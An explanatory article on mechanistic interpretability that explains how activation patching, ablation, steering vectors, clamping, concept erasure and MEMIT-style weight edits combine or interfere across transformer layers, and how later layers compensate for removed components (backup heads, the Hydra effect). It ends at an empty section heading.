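# How edits at several layers of a transformer combine, interfere and cancel

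## What does it mean to edit a transformer's activations, and when do two edits add up?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which produces intermediate numbers called activations. Activations exist only during a run, unlike the weights, which stay the same once training ends. Anyone who can run the model's code can pause it at some layer, change an activation and let the remaining layers continue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute and how, make such edits to find the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. Others use them to steer a model without retraining it, for instance towards truthful answers.

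Many studies edit one place at a time. When a run includes several edits, their effects often do not simply add, because every layer after the first edit receives a changed input and may respond to it.

### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer then makes two additions to it. An attention layer, which consists of several heads working in parallel, brings in information from earlier token positions. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) works on each position separately. For a single position the update is

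x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where x(l) is the vector that enters layer l. In many models the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads of its own layer have written to it; in some, such as Pythia-1B, both read the same vector.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what follows from this design. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes there stays until some later layer writes the negative of it. The heads of one attention layer also add their outputs independently, so the sum splits further, into single heads and even single neurons. Anything that adds an output to the stream counts as a component, and the vector at the end of the last layer is a plain sum:

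x(final) = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

To turn this vector into a prediction, the model first normalises it by dividing it by a scale σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. (This is RMSNorm; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) The unembedding matrix, which holds one direction per token in the vocabulary, then turns the result into one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Attention and MLP layers normalise their inputs in the same way.

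### A sentence to test edits on

Much of the evidence on how edits combine comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

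The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The task is still in use, although GPT-2 small is a very old model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons: the answer is one token and so easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared against a large literature.

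### Removing, replacing and adding

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and there are three common replacements for it. Suppose the component is an attention head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

- Zero ablation replaces its output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over many similar sentences with other names. The head still signals that a name comes next, but no longer which one.
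- Resample ablation inserts the output that the head had on one other sentence, say one in which Alice and Bob went to the store and Charlie gave someone a drink.

The choice of replacement value matters. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, whereas zero is an arbitrary value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays a stronger objection, that zeros and averages both put the model in states too far from any it could actually reach. Resampling avoids this problem, but a single replacement can be unrepresentative, so a stable estimate takes a fair number of them.

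Activation patching is a more deliberate version of the same operation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves, for example, the output of one MLP layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the layer's own. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the layer carries information about the landmark. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the answer is a place, stays the same, so the patch doesn't test for it.

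Patching and ablation therefore measure different quantities. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) expresses this as a formula. If a component raises a score by 5 on the source prompt and by 4 on the prompt under study, patching changes the score by the difference, +1, while zero ablation removes the component's full contribution, changing the score by −4. A component can have a large effect under one method and almost none under the other.

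Patching can go in two directions between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks. Copying the head's output from the Alice sentence into the Mary sentence is an example. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and tests whether the behaviour returns. The two tests can give different results, for reasons that will be clear once interaction is defined.

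The remaining edits steer the model's output instead of removing something from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a steering vector as a direction that, when scaled and added to an activation, shifts the output towards a chosen behaviour. The simplest method in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) runs the model on two prompts, such as a polite and a rude request, takes the difference between their activations at one layer, and adds it in a later run. Other methods average the difference over many pairs and add the vector at every token. Such an edit is additive because it leaves in place whatever the activation already held. A clamped edit instead sets the activation's value along the direction to a constant, whatever it was before.

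Some directions come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is an SAE feature. A feature might be active only on legal text, and adding a multiple of its direction would then push the model towards legal language. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* that a feature which is sparse in the dictionary still spreads over large numbers of neurons, so such an edit changes many neurons at once.

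### Direct and total effect

An edit can reach the output along two kinds of route. The changed vector travels down the residual stream to the unembedding, and it also feeds every later layer that reads it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, separate the routes with notation from causal inference. Let u be the prompt, Y(u) a logit in the ordinary run, and Y(u | do(Z = z′)) the same logit when the experimenter forces component Z to output z′. The total effect is

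TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

with all later layers free to recompute. For the direct effect, let M stand for all other components and m(u) for the outputs they had in the ordinary run:

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Here the experimenter changes Z and holds everything else fixed. Only a component at the last token position can directly affect the next-token prediction, because information from any other position must first pass through a later attention head.

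The sum from the previous pages now pays off. Write w for the unembedding direction of the token in question, with the constants from the normalisation step already multiplied in. The logit is w · x(final) / σ, and x(final) is a sum, so forcing one component from output c to output c′ gives

DE = w · (c′ − c) / σ

This formula holds only if the experimenter freezes σ at its value from the ordinary run, as McGrath and colleagues do. It is then linear in the component's output, so doubling the change doubles the direct effect, and the direct effects of two components add. If σ isn't frozen, removing a large component usually changes it, because σ depends on the whole final vector. That change rescales the contribution of every other component.

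Freezing the normalisation scale is convenient but introduces error, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They computed the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small twice, once with the frozen scale and once with the scale recomputed after subtracting the head's output. The frozen-scale result was off by an average of 49% of the true effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they fine-tuned the model to run with a constant normalisation scale, the error fell to exactly zero. Frozen-scale direct effects are therefore a decent guide to which heads matter, but they estimate the size of each head's effect poorly.

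Direct and total effects also often disagree because later computation compensates for an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, while ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later changes in the computation restore the other 0.3, which the paper calls self-repair.

### The interaction of two edits

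Call the two edits A and B, and let effect(·) be the total effect on some score. The interaction effect is

I(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

The interaction can also be read, often more usefully, as the amount by which A changes the effect of B, because effect(A and B) − effect(A) is the effect of B once A is in place. By symmetry, it is also the amount by which B changes the effect of A. If the interaction is zero, the edits add up.

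Two attention heads in the IOI task give a real case. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names. One head in GPT-2 small, number 7 in layer 10, writes against the correct name, so noising it raises the logit difference, by 1.25. With head 6 of layer 8 already noised, the same edit raises it by only 0.62. The interaction is −0.63, about half the size of the original effect. (Papers that count the drop in a score instead of the change report the opposite sign, Vaidyanathan and colleagues among them.)

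The definition also clears up the puzzle about noising and denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that produces the right answer if both of two inputs are intact (an AND gate), or if at least one is (an OR gate). Score the right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

| Gate | Direction | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | noising | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
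| AND | denoising | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| OR | noising | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| OR | denoising | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

An experimenter who noises one input of an OR gate at a time would conclude that neither input matters. The effect of patching a single input depends on whether the patch noises or denoises it, but the interaction between the two inputs is the same either way, and its sign distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate.

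In a linear network, where every layer only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds, two additive edits have exactly zero interaction. A vector added at layer 3 shifts the logit by the same amount whatever else is in the stream, including a second added vector. Edits that overwrite add up in a linear network only when neither component feeds the other. Suppose that in such a network A writes 1, B reads A and writes twice that, and the output is their sum, 3. Zeroing A lowers the output by 3, because B falls to zero as well. Zeroing B lowers it by 2. Zeroing both lowers it by 3, not 5.

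Real transformers are not linear, partly because of attention. A head multiplies the information at each earlier position by an attention weight, so when one edit changes the weights and another changes the information, their joint effect includes the product of the two changes. Ernst and colleagues reduce this to a toy network that computes x² by passing x along two branches and multiplying them. Adding δ₁ before the branches split changes the output by 2xδ₁ + δ₁². Adding δ₂ to one branch changes it by xδ₂. Making both additions changes it by the sum of those two amounts plus δ₁δ₂. With x = 3 and both additions equal to 1, the separate effects are 7 and 3 and the joint effect is 11. Halving both edits cuts the extra term to a quarter, so small edits come closer to adding up than large ones. The attention weights also come from a softmax, which makes them sum to one, so an edit that increases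 attention to one token takes it from the others.

MLP neurons are another source of interaction, because each passes its input through a nonlinear activation function. If a neuron outputs zero until its input reaches 1, two edits that each supply 0.6 have no effect alone but activate it together. The last source is normalisation, which rescales the stream at the entrance to every layer and before the logits. When one edit makes the stream longer, normalisation shrinks everything else in it, including any second edit. Of the three sources, Baroni and colleagues could remove only normalisation. Doing so did not noticeably improve attribution patching, a fast method that estimates patching effects as if the network were linear. This suggests that attention and the MLPs cause most of the method's error.

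The choice of score can also create an interaction. Suppose a model chooses between two names with a logit difference of −4, and two edits each add 2 to it alone and 4 together. The effects add up in logits. But the probability of the first name rises from 2% to 12% with either edit and to 50% with both, so two effects of 10 percentage points become a joint effect of 48. This is a good reason to prefer logit differences and to be cautious when a paper reports interactions in accuracy or probability.

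The size of the interaction depends heavily on which components the edits touch. *Accordion* (2026), which studies language models that can run at varying depth, removed pairs of layers and compared the rise in prediction error with the sum of the rises from removing each layer alone. For layers 9 and 10 the joint rise was 97% of the sum, which is almost additive, but for layers 10 and 11 it was only 47%. The interaction can also vary between sentences within one task. Khemais looked for interactions among the components that carry out the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a measurable one in three of five test cases.

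## How do added vectors and clamped values differ when several layers are edited?

The simplest way to make several edits at once is to repeat the same edit at successive layers. The result depends heavily on whether the edit adds to the residual stream or overwrites part of it.

Take a direction v of length 1. The dot product v · x is the amount of v in the stream x, and it behaves like a single coordinate of the stream. The two kinds of edit are

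additive: x → x + a v

clamped: x → x + (c − v · x) v

where a is the strength of the addition and c is the value that the clamp enforces. Written this way, a clamp is also an addition, but one of variable size: it supplies the difference between the target and whatever the stream already holds. With c = 0 it removes the direction altogether.

The skip connection carries an added vector past each later layer unchanged, and the layer then adds its output to the stream. Vectors added at later layers sum with whatever remains of the first. A clamp sets a coordinate to a fixed value, which erases any effect earlier edits had on that coordinate.

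### Three layers and one coordinate

Suppose a coordinate starts at 0 and each of three layers multiplies it by 0.7. In terms of the stream, each layer reads the coordinate and writes −0.3 times its value back. Adding 4 before the first layer leaves 1.37 at the end. If the experimenter adds 4 before every layer, the coordinate goes from 4 to 2.8, up to 6.8, down to 4.76, up to 8.76 and finally to 6.13. Clamping it to 4 before every layer leaves 2.8, because the last clamp wipes out the history and only one layer follows. Other factors give different results:

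| Each layer multiplies by | Add 4 once | Add 4 before every layer | Clamp to 4 before every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 6.13 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 6.91 | 17.5 | 4.8 |

If each of n layers multiplies the edit by a factor r, adding 4 at every layer gives a total of 4(r + r² + … + rⁿ). For r = 0.7, this total levels off at 9.3. For r = 1.2, it grows without limit and reaches about 125 after ten layers. Clamping to 4 at every layer gives 4r for any number of layers. The clamp adds 4 at the first layer, then at each later layer it adds 1.2 if r = 0.7 or subtracts 0.8 if r = 1.2. Real layers have no such constant factor, but someone who adds a vector at every layer still can't know how strong the combined edit is without knowing how the layers change that vector.

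*CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a vector at several successive layers to keep the stream from drifting back towards its unsteered course between edits. It builds each vector by averaging the directions of the relevant SAE features at that layer, so a layer with many such features doesn't get a bigger push. The number of edited layers still affects the total. Repeated addition suits directions that shrink as they pass through the layers, as with the factor of 0.7, though even there the total after three additions is more than the 4 added at each layer. If the layers amplify the direction, there is no loss to offset, and every addition increases the overshoot.

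Clamps have the opposite problem, which is that they overwrite earlier edits. Suppose each of three layers multiplies a coordinate by 0.7, and we add 10 to the coordinate before the first layer and clamp it to 4 before the second. The addition alone would leave 3.43 and the clamp alone 1.96. Together they leave 1.96, so the addition has no effect on the result and the interaction effect is −3.43. If the clamp comes before the first layer and the addition before the second, the two effects add up exactly.

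Clamping a direction once doesn't undo an earlier edit, because the edit's effects elsewhere remain. If the first layer also copies half of the coordinate into a second coordinate, the addition of 10 adds 5 to the second coordinate, which the clamp doesn't change. A later layer can copy that 5 back into the clamped coordinate, and attention heads may already have carried it to other token positions.

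A clamp also destroys information that an addition would keep. If the coordinate is 1 at one token and −1 at another, adding 4 gives 5 and 3, while clamping to 4 gives 4 at both. Later layers can then no longer use that difference between the two tokens.

### Counting the same difference twice

The usual way of measuring steering vectors makes runaway strength worse. Take the difference between polite and rude prompts in the stream after layer 10. It includes everything that the first ten layers wrote, most of which was already there after layer 9. Let d(l) be the difference after layer l, with d(0) = 0, and let i(l) = d(l) − d(l−1) be the increment, the part that appeared at layer l. If the skip connection simply passes everything on, adding the measured vector at each of three layers puts

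d(1) + d(2) + d(3) = 3 i(1) + 2 i(2) + i(3)

into the stream, although the prompts themselves only produced a difference of i(1) + i(2) + i(3). The first increment counts three times. When all increments are equal, n layers deliver (n + 1)/2 times the natural difference, which is 10.5 times over 20 layers.

The remedy is to add the full vector at the first edited layer and only the increment at each later one. The additions then sum to d(3), the difference the prompts produced.

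Increments can also come from a fine-tuned copy of the model. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) hold a layer's input fixed and compute how its output begins to change as its weights move toward their fine-tuned values. This isolates the contribution of that layer's own weights, but it does not guarantee better steering. Using these vectors at all layers instead of one raised the share of outputs in the requested style from 65% to 81% on a Qwen model and lowered it from 43% to 35% on a Mistral model.

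One reason may be a subtler kind of double counting, which remains even when each layer's edit adds only the increment. Suppose layer 1 writes 1, and layer 2 reads it and writes another 1, so that the measured difference is 1 after layer 1 and 2 after layer 2. If an experimenter adds 1 at layer 1, layer 2 responds by writing another 1, which already brings the total to 2. Adding the increment of 1 at layer 2 then makes it 3. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how features influence one another, warns that this excess could compound over many layers. A clamp avoids the excess by setting the coordinate to 1 at layer 1 and to 2 at layer 2, so it ends at 2 whether or not layer 2 responds to the first edit.

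### Why equal strengths are unequal

A strength of 4 also has a different effect at different depths. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the norm, or length, of the stream in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. It grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, so it was almost five times as long at layer 41. Attention and MLP layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so a vector's influence depends on its length relative to the stream's. A vector that is 10% as long as the stream at layer 5 would be only about 2% as long as the stream at layer 41.

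The residual stream grows with depth, so an added vector of fixed size makes up a smaller share of it at later layers. This is true whether the experimenter adds the vector at layer 41 or adds it at layer 5 and the skip connection carries it up. The two edits still aren't equivalent, because 36 layers could have acted on the early vector before layer 41. A clamped coordinate also makes up a shrinking share of the stream if it is held at 4 at every layer.

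Heimersheim and Turner guess that the stream grows because deleting old information exactly is harder than writing new information slightly larger. To delete a vector exactly, a layer has to write that vector's negative at the right length, but the normalised copy it reads no longer contains the stream's length. As larger new information is added, an edit can fade even if no later layer writes against it. At 4.5% growth per layer, this dilution alone multiplies the vector's share of the stream by 0.96 at each layer.

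The norm grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 small, but it fell across some layers in some models from the research group EleutherAI. Ameisen and colleagues found growth in their own 18-layer model and note that earlier layers have to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. Some directions therefore probably have factors above 1, like the 1.2 in the toy example.

A common-sense correction is to scale each vector to the layer that receives it. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, sets every direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the layer's median residual norm, so that a given strength produces the same fraction of that norm at every layer. Its code also applies a taper that falls from 1 at layer 0 to 0 at layer 31, so at the default strength of 0.30, the vector's length is 30% of the median norm at layer 0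 but only about 15% at layer 15.

Matching the norm makes single edits comparable but does not control the size of their sum. If ten successive layers in GPT2-XL each received a vector with 5% of the stream's length, all in the same direction, and the layers passed these vectors on unchanged, their sum would reach about 41% of the stream's ordinary length.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

Researchers sometimes test whether a model uses a concept by deleting it from the activations. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for doing this so thoroughly that no linear classifier can recover the concept. If the concept is part of speech, this requires that the activations for nouns, verbs and every other class have the same average. The smallest edit that achieves it (in mean squared distance) is

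r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the few directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Whatever value the rescaled activation had along those few directions, the formula replaces it with the average. The eraser is thus a clamp on several coordinates at once.

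One such clamp is often not enough, because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces from which a later layer can reconstruct the concept. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1, and the concept is whether they have the same sign. Both classes average to zero, so no linear classifier can separate them. But two ordinary neurons can compute the absolute value of the sum, which is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ, and this makes the concept linearly readable.

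This makes erasures at a single layer harder to interpret. In BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in missing words, erasing part-of-speech information at one layer had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. *LEACE* suggests that the model mainly uses the concept at layer 11. But recovery would produce much the same pattern, because an early erasure leaves the model many layers in which to recompute the missing information.

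The alternative is concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. It fits an eraser to the activations at layer 1, applies it, passes the scrubbed activations to the next layer, fits another eraser to that layer's output, and so on to the top. If every eraser were instead fitted to activations from ordinary runs, the later ones might miss some of the concept, because the first eraser changes what every later layer receives and outputs.

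In the experiments, each eraser acts on the normalised copy of the residual stream that its block reads. The skip connection carries the stream forward with the concept still in it, so every layer would need its own eraser even if no layer recomputed the concept.

The results below are for LLaMA and Pythia models. Prediction error is measured in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The random control deletes the same number of arbitrary directions. SAL is an older eraser that also removes all linear information but makes a larger change.

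| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequencies | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The random control is convincing evidence that the models rely on these particular directions, but it is harder to tell how much they rely on part of speech. Both erasers remove all linear information about it, yet SAL raises the error of LLaMA 7B about two and a half times as much as LEACE does, so much of SAL's effect must come from harm to other information. LEACE probably does some of this harm too, because a model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do no worse than a table of token frequencies, and the scrubbed Pythia 6.9B does considerably worse. The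 later layers probably receive inputs unlike anything in training.

### Clamping outputs over a range of layers

Ameisen and colleagues needed a multi-layer edit to check their maps of how features affect one another. They had trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so changing one feature can mean editing many layers.

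Their solution, constrained patching, begins with an unedited run that records every MLP output. For each layer in a chosen range, the experimenter changes the recorded output by the amount the altered feature would contribute there. A second run then starts from the last layer of the range, with the MLP outputs up to that point clamped to these changed values. Attention patterns stay fixed at their values from the unedited run.

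This clamps what the layers write, whereas the clamp in the toy example set the value of the stream itself. In the toy network, each layer writes 0 without an edit because the coordinate is 0. If the experimenter freezes those writes, adding 4 before every layer leaves exactly 12, whether the factor is 0.7 or 1.2. The edits within the range simply add, and nothing is counted twice. The experimenter is essentially measuring a direct effect up to the end of the range and letting the later layers respond normally.

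The drawback of clamping is that the edit has no knock-on effects inside the range. If the altered feature is at layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the edit can change a feature at layer 3, but the clamped outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of that feature's later effect. The result therefore depends on where the range ends. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" act mainly through features at layer 13 and above that promote the letter A or the whole acronym. The team expects that as the end of the range moves up, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" will level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the clamp covers more and more of the features that would have passed the effect on.

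A second method, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes the knock-on effects. But it has to convert between activations and features at every step, and the errors accumulate.

With constrained patching over three layers on 20 prompts, the maps' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing features. As the paper explains, part of that agreement is built in, because the map and the experiment use the same fixed weights between a feature and the features it feeds directly. With attention frozen, editing the first almost has to change the others. The informative part of the test is whether the effect continues to features further along.

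### Spreading one weight edit over several layers

Permanent changes to a model's weights raise the same accounting problem. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, a method that overwrites facts by the thousand, for instance so that the model names baseball as Michael Jordan's sport. It treats the last matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The pattern of active neurons at "Jordan" is the key, and the vector that the matrix writes to the stream is the value. An earlier method, ROME, changed the table at one layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several neighbouring layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J), since smaller changes to each matrix tend to make an edit more robust. It takes three steps:

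1. At layer 8, search for a vector which, added to the stream at "Jordan", makes the model answer "baseball". The stream plus this vector is the target.
2. Measure the gap between the target and the current stream at layer 8, and change the matrix at layer 3 so that it writes one sixth of the gap.
3. Run the model again with the new weights, measure the remaining gap, and have layer 4 write one fifth of it. Continue up to layer 8, which writes all that remains.

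The repeated measurement makes MEMIT resemble a clamp at layer 8, because the last layer supplies whatever is missing. It also makes the shares unequal unless the layers in between pass on each contribution unchanged. Suppose the gap is 6 and only half of what each earlier layer writes reaches layer 8. Layer 3 then writes 1, layers 4 to 7 write 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and layer 8 writes 2.7. In practice the gap may not close completely, because each new matrix is a least-squares compromise between the new facts and the old ones.

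Whether spreading an edit over several layers helps depends on how many facts are edited at once. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, ran MEMIT with and without spreading. Editing one layer was enough for single facts and for batches of up to 256 facts in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Spreading improved the results for larger batches, except in Llama-2-7B.

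A more basic criticism is that MEMIT measures a gap at the last edited layer but has every edited layer write a share of it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a simplified version that measures the gap only once, so all layers write in the same direction and only the size varies. But the direction that conveys "baseball" at layer 8 may not convey it at layer 3, where several more layers will still process it.

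Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. When they inserted each layer's share on its own, the probability of the new answer rose by almost 1 at the last edited layer and by less than 0.1 at the first. When they instead searched for a separate vector at each layer, it rose by almost 1 at every layer. This comparison is somewhat unfair to MEMIT, since a fifth or a sixth of a vector was never meant to change the answer alone, and probabilities exaggerate the gap between a partial push and a full one. A second measurement is better evidence. The value MEMIT would store at a layer differed more in direction from the one found by the separate search the further that layer was from the last edited one.

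Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error in the weights. One of its terms grows in proportion to the edited layer's distance from the last layer, but they concede that a growing upper limit does not prove a growing error. The limit is also looser than it needs to be. The term contains the factor L − l, where L is the last layer and l is the edited one, but the same derivation supports (L − l)/(L − l + 1), which never exceeds 1.

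The best evidence for the criticism is how well their alternative method, BLUE, works. When they searched for a new vector at each layer in turn, with the earlier edits in place, Llama 3 8B needed on average 25 optimisation steps at the first layer, 11 at the second and fewer than one at the third. Because two layers needed nearly all of the steps, BLUE edits only the first and last layers of the range and searches for a separate vector at each. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, almost 100% of edits succeeded with BLUE, compared with 66% with MEMIT, and the score for leaving unrelated facts alone was 84%, compared with 52%. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already succeeded 98.6% of the time, BLUE raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. These batches are smaller than the ones for which Gupta and colleagues found spreading worthwhile, so the results do not rule out a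 benefit from editing more layers with very large batches.

Equal shares in the stream also do not produce equal shares of the effect on the output. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) split the logit of the edited answer into contributions from each layer after a MEMIT edit. In one model, the edited MLP layers (4 to 8) contributed hardly more than in the unedited model, while attention contributions spiked at layers 17 to 22. Some of the rise in attention contributions is unavoidable, because the edit is at the subject's token and only attention can carry it to the end of the prompt. But in another model, edited at layers 13 to 17, later attention contributions far exceeded those in the unedited model, much as they do after a ROME edit at a single layer.

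## What happens in later layers when one component is removed?

Since 2022, researchers have often found that removing a component lowers the logit of the correct answer by much less than expected, because later layers make up part of the loss. Without this compensation, removing a component that adds 2 to the logit should lower it by at least 2, since the component's own contribution is gone and any later component that relied on it should work less well.

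### The discovery of backup heads

Wang and colleagues found this by accident while mapping the attention heads that carry out the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Three of these, the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), do most of the final step. From the last token of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

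The model seemed to have several copies of each type of head, so the team mean-ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. To their surprise, the model still did the task, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2.

After the ablation, Wang and colleagues measured again which heads directly affected the logits. The negative heads now lowered the logit for "Mary" less, and head 10.7 even raised it. Some heads that had contributed very little before the ablation became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues named eight of these backup name mover heads, choosing those that had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and belonged to no other group.

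In the intact model, four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't have changed their output in response to the ablation, because they are in the same layer as the earliest ablated heads and all heads in a layer receive the same input. Their measured effect could change only if later MLP layers and the final normalisation processed their output differently.

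The name "backup" is also a little misleading, since Rushing and Nanda later saw some of these heads moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. On the IOI task, however, backup heads are hard to spot in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one alone places a backup head above an ordinary head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The negative heads also contribute to the repair, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to them.

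Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training so that the network learns to work when parts are missing. They left open whether anything similar happened outside this task.

### The Hydra effect

A year later, McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, a useful case because it was trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For the score, they took the logit of the intact model's top answer and subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so that a shift shared by all tokens would not count.

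They resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output from another prompt, and averaged the effects over 15 such prompts. In each run they also recorded every layer's direct effect, which here means the amount its output adds to the logit.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer weakened the answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The direct effect was also poorly correlated with the effect of removal, except in the late layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model. The other later attention layers hardly changed, but several MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer now suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues called the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster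 that grew new heads when one was cut off. They concede that the myth fits loosely, since the model usually ends up weaker than before.

To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in all later layers:

CE = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers)

CE is the compensatory effect, and ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect in the ordinary run. Suppose the ablated layer added 2 to the logit. After the ablation, one later attention layer goes from adding 0.5 to adding 1.3, and one later MLP layer goes from subtracting 1 to subtracting 0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

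McGrath and colleagues computed this sum for every layer and prompt, then fitted a line for each ablated attention layer relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect. The slope is the share of the loss that later layers restore. The response was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the loss. The slope was below one for every ablated layer past layer 13, so the repair was partial.

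The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. This number describes how predictably the compensation grew with the loss from one prompt to the next, not the share of the loss restored. A layer that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%.

Compensation closely tracked direct effect only at these intermediate depths. Ablating early layers does a lot of damage, but they have almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

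The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When that layer was early, attention layers supplied much of the compensation. By layer 22, the MLP response predicted the compensation better than the attention response did, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. The most regular compensation in the study therefore does not meet the strict definition of the Hydra effect.

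McGrath and colleagues showed that compensation can arise without dropout. They consider the dropout hypothesis disproved, but dropout may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) still lists it as a possible cause, after finding that the repair of head 9.9 increased during fine-tuning on the IOI task.

### Single heads on ordinary text

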